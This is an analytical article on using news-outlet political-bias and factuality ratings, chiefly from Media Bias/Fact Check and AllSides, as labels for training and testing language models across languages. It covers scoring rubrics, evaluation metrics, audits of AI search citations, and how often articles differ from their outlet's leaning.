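# Outlet Bias Ratings as Article Labels: Measuring Political Leaning and Factuality Across Languages with Language Models

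## What is measured, and why outlet ratings are used

Outlet ratings are published judgements of whole news organisations. Two US raters, Media Bias/Fact Check and AllSides, place outlets on a scale from left to right, and Media Bias/Fact Check also grades how reliably they report facts. Researchers often label each article with its outlet's rating, then use these labels to train or test language models that recognise the political leaning of single articles. Some also apply the labels in other languages.

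On 10 October 2026 the Washington Examiner, a US news outlet, ran *Unnerved Panamanians sleep in streets as aftershocks rattle quake-hit towns* (2026). The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies reports to other outlets, provided the text. In it, Mariota, Zamorano and colleagues (2026) describe people in rural Panama waking up on the streets after earthquakes of magnitude 7.7 and 6.6. Media Bias/Fact Check rates the Examiner "Right Biased" and its factual reporting "Mixed". Anyone who builds a dataset by copying those ratings will label the earthquake report right-leaning and mixed in factuality without reading it. ABC News (2026) carried the same AP report, and that copy would get whatever rating ABC has.

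### Leaning, factuality and what carries them

Political leaning is a position on a left–right scale. Factuality is how reliably an outlet or article reports facts. Leaning does not determine factuality, since a fiercely partisan column may have every figure right.

The number of steps on each scale depends on the dataset and on whether outlets or articles are rated. *SAFARI* (Azizov, Mujahid and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of news in ten languages built on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, uses five steps for an outlet's leaning (left, left-center, center, right-center, right) and three for an article's. Its factuality scale runs from very high to very low, with six steps for outlets and five for articles.

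Researchers define "center" in different ways. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, use it for articles with a centrist ideology, and explicitly not for articles without any politics, such as sports reports. Azizov and colleagues use outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check calls "least biased" as their middle category. Under the first definition, the earthquake report has no correct label, because left, center and right all imply a political position and the report has none.

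An outlet, an article and a language model can each have a leaning. An outlet's leaning depends partly on what it chooses to cover, and Media Bias/Fact Check includes story selection in its definition of right bias. Story selection can't be a property of a single article. The Examiner's rating rests on its editorial positions, and its "Mixed" grade on several failed fact checks. Both judgements could be fair to the Examiner and still be useless as descriptions of a wire report from Panama. A language model's leaning concerns what it writes about politics or which sources it cites.

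### Distant supervision

Researchers take a list of rated outlets, download articles from each one, and attach the outlet's rating to every article. This is a form of distant supervision, which means labelling data automatically from an outside source instead of reading each item. The copied rating is called a projected label. Azizov and colleagues also look for sections on political, economic and social issues and keep only articles of 500 to 1,500 words. These filters would remove some wire reports, but many would remain.

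Researchers use outlet ratings mostly because labelling articles individually takes so much work. Baly and colleagues say article-level labels are rare because reading takes a lot of time and expertise, and the verdicts can be subjective. *SAFARI* contains 186,305 articles with a label for leaning, and all but the 17,456 from AllSides got it from their outlet. At five minutes an article, one reader would need about 14,000 hours to label the rest, or seven years of full-time work, and more than one reader would be needed because verdicts can be subjective. According to Baly and colleagues, a 2019 competition on detecting extremely partisan news had 754,000 articles with projected labels but only 1,273 that people had labelled by hand.

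Labeling each article with its outlet's rating saves researchers from having to rate every article themselves. Raters have already assessed samples of the outlet's content, using editorial reviews or reader surveys. Some labels will be wrong, because outlets publish articles that do not share their leaning.

How much these errors matter depends on whether the labels are used for training or testing. In training, a model can often learn the right pattern from labels that are mostly correct, provided the mistakes are scattered. Mistakes from copying outlet ratings onto articles are not scattered, since every wire report in the Examiner gets the same wrong label. In testing, the model is scored against the labels, so it loses a point for classifying the earthquake report correctly. Baly and colleagues similarly accept distant supervision for training but call its use for testing problematic.

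### Two ways to use a language model

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text, usually by predicting missing or following words. A multilingual model has learned from many languages, and it tends to represent a Spanish sentence and its English translation similarly. A classifier trained in one language may therefore work in another, which is called cross-lingual transfer.

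Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on labelled examples of one task. The model predicts a label for each example, and the training program compares the prediction with the correct label and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that label more likely next time. Azizov and colleagues fine-tuned four multilingual models on 83,180 English articles, going through the full set three times. In zero-shot use, the researcher gives the model a description of the task and the article, without any labelled examples, and reads the label from the reply.

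On English articles with projected labels, the fine-tuned models, voting together, reached an F1 of 82.6 for leaning, while a pair of zero-shot models, Mistral 7B and LLaMA 2 7B, reached 46.8. This gap is weak evidence about zero-shot use in general. Both zero-shot models were small models from 2023, far behind current systems, and they read machine-made summaries instead of the articles. The fine-tuned models had also trained on labels from the same source as the test labels, so they learned whatever mistakes those labels share.

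### How to read the scores

The table below shows how two imaginary models labelled eight invented articles. The last column is for a majority-class baseline, a program that ignores the text and always gives the most common label.

| Article | Correct label | Model A | Model B | Always "center" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | left | center |
| 2 | left | center | right | center |
| 3 | center | center | center | center |
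| 4 | center | center | center | center |
| 5 | center | center | center | center |
| 6 | center | right | right | center |
| 7 | right | right | right | center |
| 8 | right | center | left | center |
| **Accuracy** | | 62.5% | 62.5% | 50% |
| **Macro F1** | | 61.1 | 58.6 | 22.2 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, five out of eight for both models.

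F1 is calculated separately for each label. Model A labels five articles "center" and is right about three, so its precision for center is 60%. It finds three of the four center articles, so its recall is 75%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 66.7. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Weighted F1, which Azizov and colleagues report, gives common labels more weight, so a macro score from one study cannot be compared with a weighted score from another. The do-nothing program in the last column has a macro F1 of 22.2, but its weighted F1 would be 33.3.

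Mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted label and the correct one, so lower is better. With left as 0, center as 1 and right as 2, mistaking left for center is an error of 1, and mistaking left for right is an error of 2. Models A and B have the same accuracy, but Model B twice mistakes one end of the scale for the other, and its mean absolute error is higher than that of the program that reads nothing.

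Real results can be just as contradictory. Baly and colleagues tested the language model BERT on articles from outlets that were not in its training data. Its accuracy was 36.75%, below the majority-class baseline's 41.67% on the same articles. Its average error was slightly better than the baseline's, at 0.90 steps against 0.92. Its macro F1 was much higher, at 35.53 against 19.61, so the F1 scores alone would give readers much too good an impression of BERT.

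When a study reports no baseline, readers can often calculate one from the label counts. In *SAFARI*, 22,468 of the 47,489 non-English articles carry the label "right", so a program that always answered "right" would be correct 47.3% of the time. On those 47,489 articles, the best fine-tuned system scored 63.6%, and the two zero-shot models together scored 44.4%.

### The model as judge and the model as subject

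"Political bias in language models" can refer to two separate questions, which discussions often mix up. The first is how well a model recognises leaning in news that researchers show it. Researchers check its answers against an answer key, which gives a score of the kind above. The second is which way the model's own output leans. This question has no answer key, and the result is a position on a scale or a set of percentages.

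How well a model sorts articles by political leaning is weak evidence of the model's own leaning. A model could sort articles almost perfectly and still cite outlets from only one side. Its sorting errors may offer a hint. If it keeps rating center articles as right-leaning, it may lean left itself. But it may also have learned from raters who draw the line in a different place, or it may be recognizing the outlet by its style. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a separate experiment.

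Both kinds of study use outlet ratings. When a model is the judge, researchers grade its answers against the ratings. They also use the ratings as a scale for the sources a model cites when the model itself is the subject.

### Auditing what AI search cites

The second use has become common in audits of AI search systems, which answer questions in prose and cite web pages in support. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 366,087 citations from 12 models by OpenAI, Perplexity and Google, taken from answers to real users between March and May 2025. About 9% of the citations led to news outlets, and Yang scored the outlet rather than the cited article. The score is based on the voter registration of Twitter users who shared the outlet's links. It runs from −1 (mostly Democrats) to +1 (mostly Republicans), and scores between −0.33 and 0.33 count as center.

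OpenAI's models took 14.5% of their news citations from left-leaning outlets, 0.3% from right-leaning ones and the rest from the center. For Perplexity, the left and right shares were 23.6% and 1.2%. Yang interprets these figures as a pronounced left-leaning bias.

These percentages are sensitive to how a few large outlets are labeled. AP accounts for 12.2% of OpenAI's news citations, and Yang's score puts it in the center. According to Fortune (2026), the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, puts AP among the "leftist" outlets. Labeling AP as left-leaning would raise OpenAI's left-leaning share from 14.5% to almost 27%, with no change in the pages the models cited.

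Other audits have found different leanings. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, used Media Bias/Fact Check labels to compare Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, with traditional search. The summaries cited fewer left-leaning sources and more right-leaning and centrist ones. This may be consistent with Yang's result, since a system can cite mostly left and center outlets and still cite fewer left-leaning ones than traditional search does. In Iceland, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) used a national audience survey and found that 57% of matched references went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. Those 153 references went to only nine outlets, so one doubtful label could change the result considerably.

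Some outlet labels count directly toward a grade. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about the news, scores the sources in an answer partly by whether the outlet is under state control. It flags Al Jazeera and Russia's RT but exempts the BBC. The quality ratings that Yang uses, however, put Al Jazeera in the high-quality group.

A wrong label in an audit can harm an outlet or a company, or mislead the public about either. Yang suggests that AI search may need ranking methods that account for political diversity and source credibility. In such a system, a mistaken rating would affect how often users see an outlet on every subject it covers.

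A regulator has already reacted to a count based on outlet labels. The Media Research Center used AllSides' ratings to sort 620 top stories that Apple's news app featured in January 2026 into 440 from the left, 180 from the center and none from the right, as Fox Business reported in *Apple News boosts left-leaning news outlets, shuts out conservative sources*. All 620 items therefore received a political label, including 30 from the sports site The Athletic and 27 pieces of Apple's own content, mostly links to a podcast. In February the chairman of the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, wrote to Apple's chief executive that favouring articles for their perceived viewpoint may break the law in some circumstances. NewsBusters (2026), in *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion*, counted eight stories from right-leaning outlets in the app's daily selections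 after the letter became news.

Outlet ratings are a reasonable way to measure which publishers Apple promotes, but a poor way to measure what its readers learn. AllSides (2026) is open about this in its own audit, *Apple News Continues to Show Left-Wing Bias*, which counts any New York Times article as "Lean Left" whatever its content. AllSides rates the *Washington Examiner* "Lean Right". So if Apple's editors had featured the Examiner's copy of the earthquake report in place of AP's own, a count like the Media Research Center's would have included one more story from the right and one fewer from the left, even though readers would have seen the same report.

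One check on such labels is convergent validity, which is agreement between independently made measures of the same thing. For instance, the researchers who developed the audience score used in Yang's audit found that it agreed closely with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and AllSides. This supports the score as a measure of outlets but leaves open how well it describes any one article.

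## Choosing a source of outlet ratings

Many datasets in this field use labels from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). It has rated more than 11,000 outlets, and one download can supply both a leaning benchmark and a factuality benchmark. In July 2026 a case was published for not using MBFC at all, based mostly on how it arrives at its ratings.

### How MBFC scores an outlet

According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, a reviewer reads at least ten headlines and five full news stories, and may read many more if the outlet is large or its reporting is inconsistent. The reviewer gives four marks between −10 (left) and +10 (right). Their weighted average is the leaning score. This is MBFC's own example:

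| Part | Weight | Mark | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic system | 35% | −2.5 | −0.875 |
| Social values | 35% | −7.5 | −2.625 |
| Balance of news reporting | 15% | −5 | −0.75 |
| Editorial bias | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **−4.25** |

The economic mark runs from communism to laissez-faire capitalism, and the social mark covers subjects such as abortion and immigration. An outlet is "Least Biased" if its total is between −1.9 and +1.9, left-center or right-center if the total is 2.0 to 4.9 from zero in either direction, and left or right if it is 5.0 or more from zero. The outlet in the example is therefore left-center.

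These weights are awkward for labeling news articles because news reporting counts for only 15%. An outlet with the most extreme possible score for news and zeros elsewhere totals 1.5 and is still rated "Least Biased". An outlet with perfectly balanced news and −7.5 for everything else totals −6.4, so each of its balanced news stories would get the projected label "left". Few real outlets are that lopsided, but a newspaper with sober news reporting and a combative opinion section comes fairly close.

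The factuality score also has four parts, each marked from 0 to 10, and lower is better. For failed fact checks (40%), each one from the past five years adds a point, up to ten, unless the outlet has corrected the error. Misinformation that MBFC itself documents counts in the same way. Sourcing (25%) covers the evidence behind an outlet's claims, and transparency (25%) covers whether it discloses details such as its owners, funding and authors. One-sidedness (10%) covers missing viewpoints and emotional language.

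An outlet is rated "Very High" only if its total is exactly 0. The other grades are "High" (0.1–1.9), "Mostly Factual" (2.0–4.4), "Mixed" (4.5–6.4), "Low" (6.5–8.4) and "Very Low" (8.5–10). The table shows the formula applied to three invented outlets and to MBFC's own example.

| Outlet | Failed fact checks | Sourcing | Transparency | One-sidedness | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
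| Clean record, completely one-sided | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | High |
| Ten failed fact checks, otherwise perfect | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | Mostly Factual |
| No failed fact checks, no sources, anonymous | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5.0 | Mixed |
| MBFC's example | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5.45 | Mixed |

A completely one-sided outlet misses the top grade, "Very High", even if it gets every fact right. A mark of just 1 for one-sidedness is enough to rule out that grade, which may be why Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* lists only 135 outlets with it, out of more than 10,000. One-sidedness matters less lower down the scale, since it can never add more than one point to the score.

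Of the other two invented outlets, one has failed ten fact checks and is still rated "Mostly Factual", while the other has failed none yet gets the worse grade of "Mixed". Such combinations must be rare, and MBFC can also class an outlet as "Questionable" whatever its total. But an outlet can clearly be graded "Mixed" even if fact-checkers have never caught it in an error.

MBFC counts failed fact checks without dividing by the number of stories published, so a site that runs 200 stories a day is allowed as many failures as one that runs two a week. The count also depends partly on whom fact-checkers choose to examine. In August 2023, a three-person AllSides panel noted that FactCheck.org, one of the fact-checkers MBFC names, was more likely to check Donald Trump and other Republicans than Democrats. This may only reflect who made more checkable claims, and it does not make any of FactCheck.org's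 verdicts wrong.

MBFC also publishes a "credibility" rating, which researchers should not use as a factuality label. MBFC gives each outlet up to four points for factuality, up to three for being close to the center, and up to three for traffic and age. It then deducts one or two points from outlets in countries with little press freedom. In MBFC's example, this deduction lowers the Bangkok Post from six points ("High Credibility") to five ("Medium"). In a multilingual benchmark, some of the difference between languages would therefore come from where outlets publish.

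Before 2025, MBFC calculated its leaning score differently and included factuality in it. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) quotes MBFC's 2024 example, in which CNN scored 4 for biased wording, 4 for factual accuracy and sourcing, 9 for story choice and 5 for political affiliation. The average was 5.5, or "Moderate Left Bias". If CNN had scored 0 for factual accuracy and sourcing, its leaning score would have been 4.5 without any change in its politics.

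The current data mix old and new ratings because MBFC applies the 2025 rubric to an outlet only when it reviews it for the first time or re-reviews it. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, last updated in 2024, MBFC promises to review high-traffic outlets every year and the rest every two or three years. A small outlet last reviewed in late 2024 could therefore keep its old rating until 2027.

### AllSides, Ad Fontes and NewsGuard

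The usual alternatives measure different things, and only one of them covers both leaning and reliability.

| | MBFC | AllSides | Ad Fontes | NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates | Leaning and factuality | Leaning | Leaning and reliability | Reliability |
| Who decides | The owner, with researchers | Mixed panels and surveys | Panels of three or more analysts | The company |
| Scale | −10 to +10; 0 to 10 | −6 to +6 | −42 to +42; 0 to 64 | 0 to 100 |
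| Outlets | Over 11,000 | Over 2,400 | 2,952 web and print | 8,178 (2022) |
| Yardstick for left and right | Mainly US politics | The average American | US officials; national politics abroad | None |

AllSides does not rate accuracy because, it says, it does "not assume we know the truth". It rates political leaning in two main ways. In an editorial review, six to nine people from the left, center and right look through an outlet's homepage, headlines, articles and photos, and each gives the outlet a numerical rating for leaning. In a blind survey, ordinary Americans rate articles without the outlet's name and branding, so they can't simply rate its reputation. A December 2024 survey had 761 participants and covered five outlets, including AP and Breitbart.

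Many ratings are based on less evidence. Some outlets have had only an "independent review", in which one person at AllSides looks at the content and reaches a general conclusion. AllSides gives every rating a confidence level, which a benchmark builder can use to leave out those with the least support.

In February, AllSides (2026) introduced a faster method in which six reviewers separately rate 15 headlines and seven articles drawn at random from an outlet's homepage over several days. The first outlet rated this way was The Bulwark, a site founded by conservative critics of Trump. AllSides moved it from "Lean Right" to "Left", skipping two categories. The articles that reviewers identified as left-leaning attacked Trump and his policies. If researchers label each article with its outlet's rating, they train a classifier to treat such articles as right-leaning under the old rating and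 left-leaning under the new one.

AllSides' *Media Bias* limits most ratings to written online content. It describes them as the average view of Americans, so they are a poor basis for labelling Spanish or Arabic newspapers.

Ad Fontes Media rates individual articles and episodes and builds outlet ratings from them. Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues report in *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* 94,600 article and episode ratings by July 2026, each from a panel with equal numbers of left-leaning, center-leaning and right-leaning analysts. The analysts first score an article alone, then compare scores and may adjust them, so the final scores are not independent. The company samples the articles that an outlet features most prominently over several news cycles.

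Ad Fontes gives unreliable and strongly biased items extra weight in an outlet's score, using a formula it keeps secret. An outlet that publishes 90 sober reports and ten wild ones will therefore score worse than its typical article. This is sensible as a warning to readers but unhelpful to someone who wants to label the 90 sober reports. Otero and colleagues place an article in the middle of the bias scale if it is centrist, balanced, minimally biased or apolitical, so the earthquake report from Panama would be labeled correctly.

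Since March 2025 Ad Fontes has also rated more than 140 outlets that mainly cover news outside the United States, in countries including Germany, France, Italy and Spain. It places each outlet on its own country's political spectrum, which suits a multilingual benchmark better than a US scale does. However, the analysts live in the United States and may rely on translation tools.

NewsGuard has no left–right scale, so it can supply only factuality labels. It scores websites on nine criteria, which, according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, include whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. Researchers usually treat sites that score below 60 as unreliable. The scores are proprietary, and NewsGuard allowed Lin, Lasser and colleagues, whose comparison of raters is discussed below, to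 print only five of them. A team that wants to publish its labels should probably use another source.

### The case against MBFC

Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues want researchers to stop using MBFC altogether. Their paper makes a complaint about method and also proposes a political theory, and a reader can accept one without the other.

Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues began with papers in the Scopus database that mention MBFC, collected everything those papers cite and everything that cites them, and repeated the search from each new paper that mentioned MBFC. Of the 10,642 papers they gathered, 372 (3.5%) mention it. This is good evidence that MBFC is widely used, but 3.5% is not the share of any field that relies on it, because the search started from papers that mention MBFC, spread into unrelated subjects, and counted mentions whether or not the paper used the data. They also say that they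 could not get the text of 61% of the papers, but their table lists 6,514 papers with text, which is 61% of the total, so they probably swapped the shares with and without text.

The descriptions of MBFC in the 372 papers are more damaging than the number of papers. Forty-two of the papers contain the phrase "fact-checking organization", often as a description of MBFC. Dave Van Zandt, who works in healthcare, owns the company and makes all final editorial decisions. MBFC says that nobody on its team is a professional journalist. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues found no paper that adequately explains this.

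MBFC names four other researchers and also uses paid contractors, so calling it "one person's hobby" goes too far. But one person has the final say, and no panel averages out his judgement. MBFC says that reviewers with different politics generally reach similar ratings in its internal tests, but it gives no figures.

MBFC does not explain why economics should count for 35% in its rubric, or why "Mostly Factual" covers a wider range than the grades around it. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues could not find the rubric's definitions in any of the 18 references on MBFC's methodology page when they examined it.

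Some of their examples are better than others. They argue that an outlet that supported Nazi Germany could hardly be rated right of center, because the economic scale they quote puts state control of business on the far left. The arithmetic almost supports this. Such an outlet would score +3.0 with −10 for economics and +10 for everything else, which earns the mild label "Right-Center".

Their complaint about the Huffington Post is weaker. They point out that MBFC gives it the leftmost label in the data, although it does not call for government ownership of industry. But an outlet doesn't need to hold that position to be labeled "left". The label starts at −5.0, and an outlet with −2.5 for economics, −10 for social values and −5 for each of the other two parts would score −5.9. They have a better case with Arab News, a Saudi paper that MBFC rates right-center. MBFC's report on it doesn't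 mention economics, so an outsider can't tell how the reviewer arrived at a third of the score.

The 2025 change of rubric is the most serious issue for anyone comparing datasets. Either leaning scores from before and after the change measure different things, or MBFC did not follow its published rubrics when it produced the ratings. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues go too far in saying that nobody can measure the effect because no archive of the earlier data exists. A public file from the 2023 comparison of raters contains MBFC's ratings of 3,216 outlets as of November 2022, and older benchmarks preserve labels too. Someone could compare these with current ratings and count the differences, although some will reflect changes in the outlets themselves.

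The paper shows that MBFC's ratings are opinions based on an unexplained formula. That is a good reason not to call them ground truth, but a weaker reason to discard them. The paper does not show that the ratings are wrong, since it compares only a few of them with what the outlets published.

The political theory concerns hegemony, the common-sense ideas that a ruling class spreads to keep its position. On this account, American conservatives spent decades using groups such as Accuracy in Media, founded in 1969, and later Fox News, to persuade the public that the mainstream press was liberal. MBFC then turned that belief into data, and researchers trusted the data because it looked familiar.

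The history may be right, but the paper has little evidence connecting it to MBFC. Its authors suspect that the old campaigns influenced the rubric, but admit that they cannot know without citations. The theory is also hard to test, because they treat MBFC's agreement with common opinion as a sign of hegemony and would presumably have treated disagreement as a sign of unreliability. Testing it would require a measure of political leaning that does not depend on people's impressions of the press. According to The Luddite's *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026), the project began as a post on a self-described anticapitalist blog. This origin helps explain the theory but does not affect whether MBFC can justify its weights.

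### What agreement between raters shows

The best evidence for MBFC is that other raters tend to agree with it about quality. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser et al., 2023) compared six sets of ratings that together cover 11,520 websites. The sets came from MBFC, Ad Fontes, NewsGuard, eight professional fact-checkers, a compilation of published lists of problematic sites, and the Iffy index of unreliable sources.

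They put every set of ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the correlation between each pair, using the websites that both had rated. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The results ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. One set of ratings accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in the other at 0.86 (0.86² = 0.74), but only about a tenth at 0.32. "High agreement" is therefore accurate for some pairs but overstates how closely others match.

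None of this evidence concerns political leaning. Where a rater had a bias scale, Lin and colleagues converted it to "unbiasedness", so that far-left and far-right outlets both scored low. Two raters could agree perfectly on this scale and still disagree about which side an outlet was on. Support for MBFC's leaning labels has to come from other evidence, such as the audience-based score from Yang's audit, which agrees closely with them.

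The six sets are not independent either. The Iffy index lists websites that MBFC rated low in credibility, so it can't confirm MBFC's judgement. Lin and colleagues also had to score every website missing from that index as reliable, including websites that MBFC had never rated. This probably made some correlations lower than they should be.

Lin and colleagues then combined the ratings into a single score, which captures 68% of the variation. That figure overstates how much the raters agree. Most websites lacked a score from most sources, so they used a model to predict the missing scores from the ones they had. They made several versions of the completed data and kept the one with the highest average correlation, so the raw correlations are better evidence of agreement.

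Raters whose scores correlate highly can still disagree widely about a single outlet. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, scores 0.75 from MBFC, 0.60 from Ad Fontes and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. Each rater also needs its own cut-off. A threshold of 0.60 would class 80% of the fact-checkers' websites as unreliable, but only 29% of Ad Fontes's. Part of that gap arises because the fact-checkers' list contained many fake-news sites.

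Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues reply that the raters agree because they all try to be neutral by consulting average people, and so pick up the same common sense. This explanation fits AllSides' surveys reasonably well, but not NewsGuard's nine criteria or the professional fact-checkers. Even at Ad Fontes, half of the analysts have a graduate degree.

Raters may also share errors for more ordinary reasons. They may rely on the same published fact checks. MBFC lowers an outlet's factuality rating for one-sidedness, and Ad Fontes Media says that bias and reliability correlate on its chart partly because of how it laid out the axes. Raters also endorse each other. On MBFC's page *Ad Fontes Media*, updated in July 2026, Van Zandt (2018) calls that company's methodology sound and rates the company "Least Biased". NewsGuard has given MBFC a score of 100 out of 100, according to PIEGraph's *Methods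 and Data*. Lin and colleagues accept that any bias common to all the raters would remain in the combined score.

The agreement shows that MBFC's view of quality reflects more than Van Zandt's personal taste. It supports using the factuality ratings to compare large groups of outlets, preferably with a second rater as a check, but not treating a particular outlet's grade as a fact.

Lin and colleagues also illustrate the other side's complaint, since they describe MBFC as the work of "researchers and journalists".

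MBFC has answered its critics only indirectly. Its page *About Media Bias / Fact Check*, updated on 27 July 2026, cites the count of 372 papers as a sign of broad recognition but leaves out the conclusions of the paper that made the count. MBFC concedes there that it does not consider its ratings "unquestionable scientific ground truth", and it asks researchers not to describe it as a conventional fact-checking organization. It also argues that people should judge a rater by its methods and record, not only by who owns it. That is reasonable, but it makes the missing explanation of the weights more of a problem. On its methodology page, MBFC now asks researchers to "apply the data within its intended source-level scope", which would exclude much of the work that copies ratings onto articles.

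### Ratings used for whole outlets

One recent dataset, MBFC-2025, does stay within that scope. *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* (2026) introduces the dataset, which gives each of 2,550 outlets one label for leaning and one for factuality. The task is to predict both labels from the outlet's articles, its Wikipedia page and three networks that connect it to other sites. The networks connect sites that share an audience, sites that link to each other, and sites that GPT-3.5 named as similar.

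When a model rates an outlet from its articles, it classifies each one and combines the results by vote. It may still misclassify the outlet's wire reports, but the results for other articles can outweigh those errors, and only the outlet's overall rating counts.

The drawback is a much smaller test set. MBFC-2025 has 254 test outlets, while an article dataset can have tens of thousands of items. Only 30 of the 2,550 outlets have "Very High" factuality, so a proportional split leaves about three of them for testing, and a single mistake would change recall for that label by a third. Readers should also compare any accuracy figure with the majority-class baselines, which, based on the label counts, are roughly 30% for leaning (759 right-center outlets) and 53% for factuality (1,347 "High" outlets).

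These outlets are also not a representative sample of the news. The two right-leaning steps of the scale contain 1,163 outlets, and the two left-leaning steps contain 682. MBFC's full list has a similar tilt, which MBFC attributes to the sites that users submit and to the growth of right-leaning networks online, including more than 1,000 websites it has traced to such networks.

### What to record

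Benchmark makers should report the date they downloaded the ratings and, if possible, when the rater last reviewed each outlet. Keeping the file is also useful, because a later download may not contain the same outlets. MBFC had reviewed 10,808 outlets by July 2026 but listed only 9,850 as live, because it removes imposters and inactive sites. The PIEGraph team, which scores news sources, found that 25 of the 3,761 rows in the file it received from MBFC were duplicates or outlets no longer on MBFC's site.

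Citing "the 2025 methodology" does not identify the version precisely enough. The economic definitions that Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues quoted in July had changed by 19 August 2026. MBFC had replaced "Democratic Socialism" with "Social Democracy" and no longer defined communism as full government ownership. MBFC's "Low" grade for factuality starts at 7 in *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, but at 6.5 on the current page. A saved copy of the methodology page shows which definitions and cutoffs applied when it was saved.

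The scale needs the same care, because it differs between sources. MBFC scores leaning from −10 to +10 and describes seven categories, five of which appear in its data. AllSides uses a scale from −9 to +9 in its blind surveys but caps final ratings at −6 and +6. A team that merges left-center with left or with center should say which, because the merger alone can change a model's score.

Finally, the makers should list every category they dropped. MBFC's data give some outlets the label "Questionable", "Conspiracy-Pseudoscience", "Pro-Science" or "Satire" instead of a left–right label, so they do not fit on a five-step scale. The first two categories make up MBFC's 3,160 low-credibility outlets. Of those that MBFC places on one side, 1,231 lean right and 527 lean left, so dropping them removes far more unreliable outlets from the right than from the left. MBFC-2025's factuality scale also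 lacks "Mostly Factual", a grade that MBFC gives to 1,161 outlets. Anyone comparing MBFC-2025 with another benchmark needs to know whether those outlets became "High", became "Mixed" or were dropped.

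## Giving articles their outlet's leaning, and measuring the error

A projected label is right only when an article shares its outlet's leaning. Researchers who use projected labels argue that few articles depart from their outlet's leaning, and two checks seem to support this.

For the first measurement of this error, Baly and colleagues downloaded 34,737 articles by 73 outlets from AllSides, each labeled left, center or right, and compared every article's label with its outlet's. The two differed for only 1,080 articles (3.11%). They concluded that articles generally share their outlet's leaning, though many do not.

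Azizov and colleagues made the second while building *SAFARI*. They picked articles at random from AllSides and compared AllSides' label for the article with MBFC's label for the outlet. The labels matched for 471 of 500 articles (94.2%) in one sample and 945 of 1,000 (94.5%) in another.

Researchers now cite the 3.11% figure to justify other datasets as well. In *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, Volf and Simko (2025) combined 12 datasets labeled for political leaning. Seven of them, containing about three-quarters of the texts, take their labels from AllSides, and five of those seven give each article its outlet's rating. Volf and Simko admit that using outlet ratings introduces errors but call them acceptable, citing the 3.11% figure.

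Both checks depend on AllSides having labelled the articles separately from the outlets. If it gave each article its outlet's rating, the first check compares AllSides' outlet ratings with themselves.

### Where AllSides' article labels come from

AllSides rates outlets through blind surveys, editorial reviews, third-party analysis, independent reviews and community feedback. Baly and colleagues believed that it rates individual articles this way, but the page they cite for the process now says that AllSides assigns a rating to "each media outlet or writer". People read single articles in the blind surveys, but their answers go into one rating for the source.

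AllSides' other pages fit this reading. *How Did We Get That Bias Rating?* (2013) explains that some ratings are preliminary because the site often finds interesting articles for which it has "limited source bias info". This lack of information would hardly matter if someone had rated the articles. A 2023 guide describes the site's best-known feature as three side-by-side headlines from sources AllSides has rated left, center and right. According to *News Curation Principles*, updated in April 2025, the site's editors use the same ratings to pick an even amount of content from each side every day.

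AllSides also uses outlet ratings to check its own balance. For the first half of 2025, it reported that 11% of what it featured came from outlets it rates "Left", 25% from "Lean Left", 30% from "Center", 18% from "Lean Right" and 16% from "Right". It presumably counted by outlet because it does not have a separate rating for every article.

The workload is another reason for doubt. AllSides began rating bias in 2012, so labelling 34,737 articles by 2020 would have meant reading about 12 a day for eight years. It had no tool for single articles until September 2024, when it announced one that uses GPT-4o to estimate an article's bias (*Uncover Bias with Our New AI-Enhanced Bias Checker Tool*).

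Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, which lists Baly and colleagues' dataset among those that infer an article's label from its source.

All of this evidence suggests that articles inherit their outlets' AllSides labels, but it is circumstantial because none of it is a direct statement from AllSides. Benchmark builders should treat the labels as inherited until AllSides says otherwise.

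The most likely reason that 1,080 labels differ from the outlet's is that AllSides rates some writers and opinion pages separately. Baly and colleagues reproduce an AllSides page about the end of the 2020 coronavirus lockdowns. One of its three items is a column arguing that the lockdown should end, and AllSides lists the source as the columnist, Marc A. Thiessen, whom it places on the right. Thiessen writes for the Washington Post. In a dataset that lists the column under the Post, its label would differ from the outlet's, even if nobody at AllSides had read the column.

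Changes in outlets' ratings could explain other mismatches. If old articles keep the rating they had when AllSides posted them, each change like The Bulwark's adds more.

Software now picks hundreds of articles a day for AllSides from thousands of sources, and some can appear in search results without an editor having reviewed them. Data collected from AllSides today may include these articles, and for them, at least, a claim of expert annotation would be very hard to defend.

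### What the two checks measure

If the labels are inherited, the 3.11% measures how often AllSides rates a writer or section differently from the rest of the outlet, and it doesn't depend on the content of the articles.

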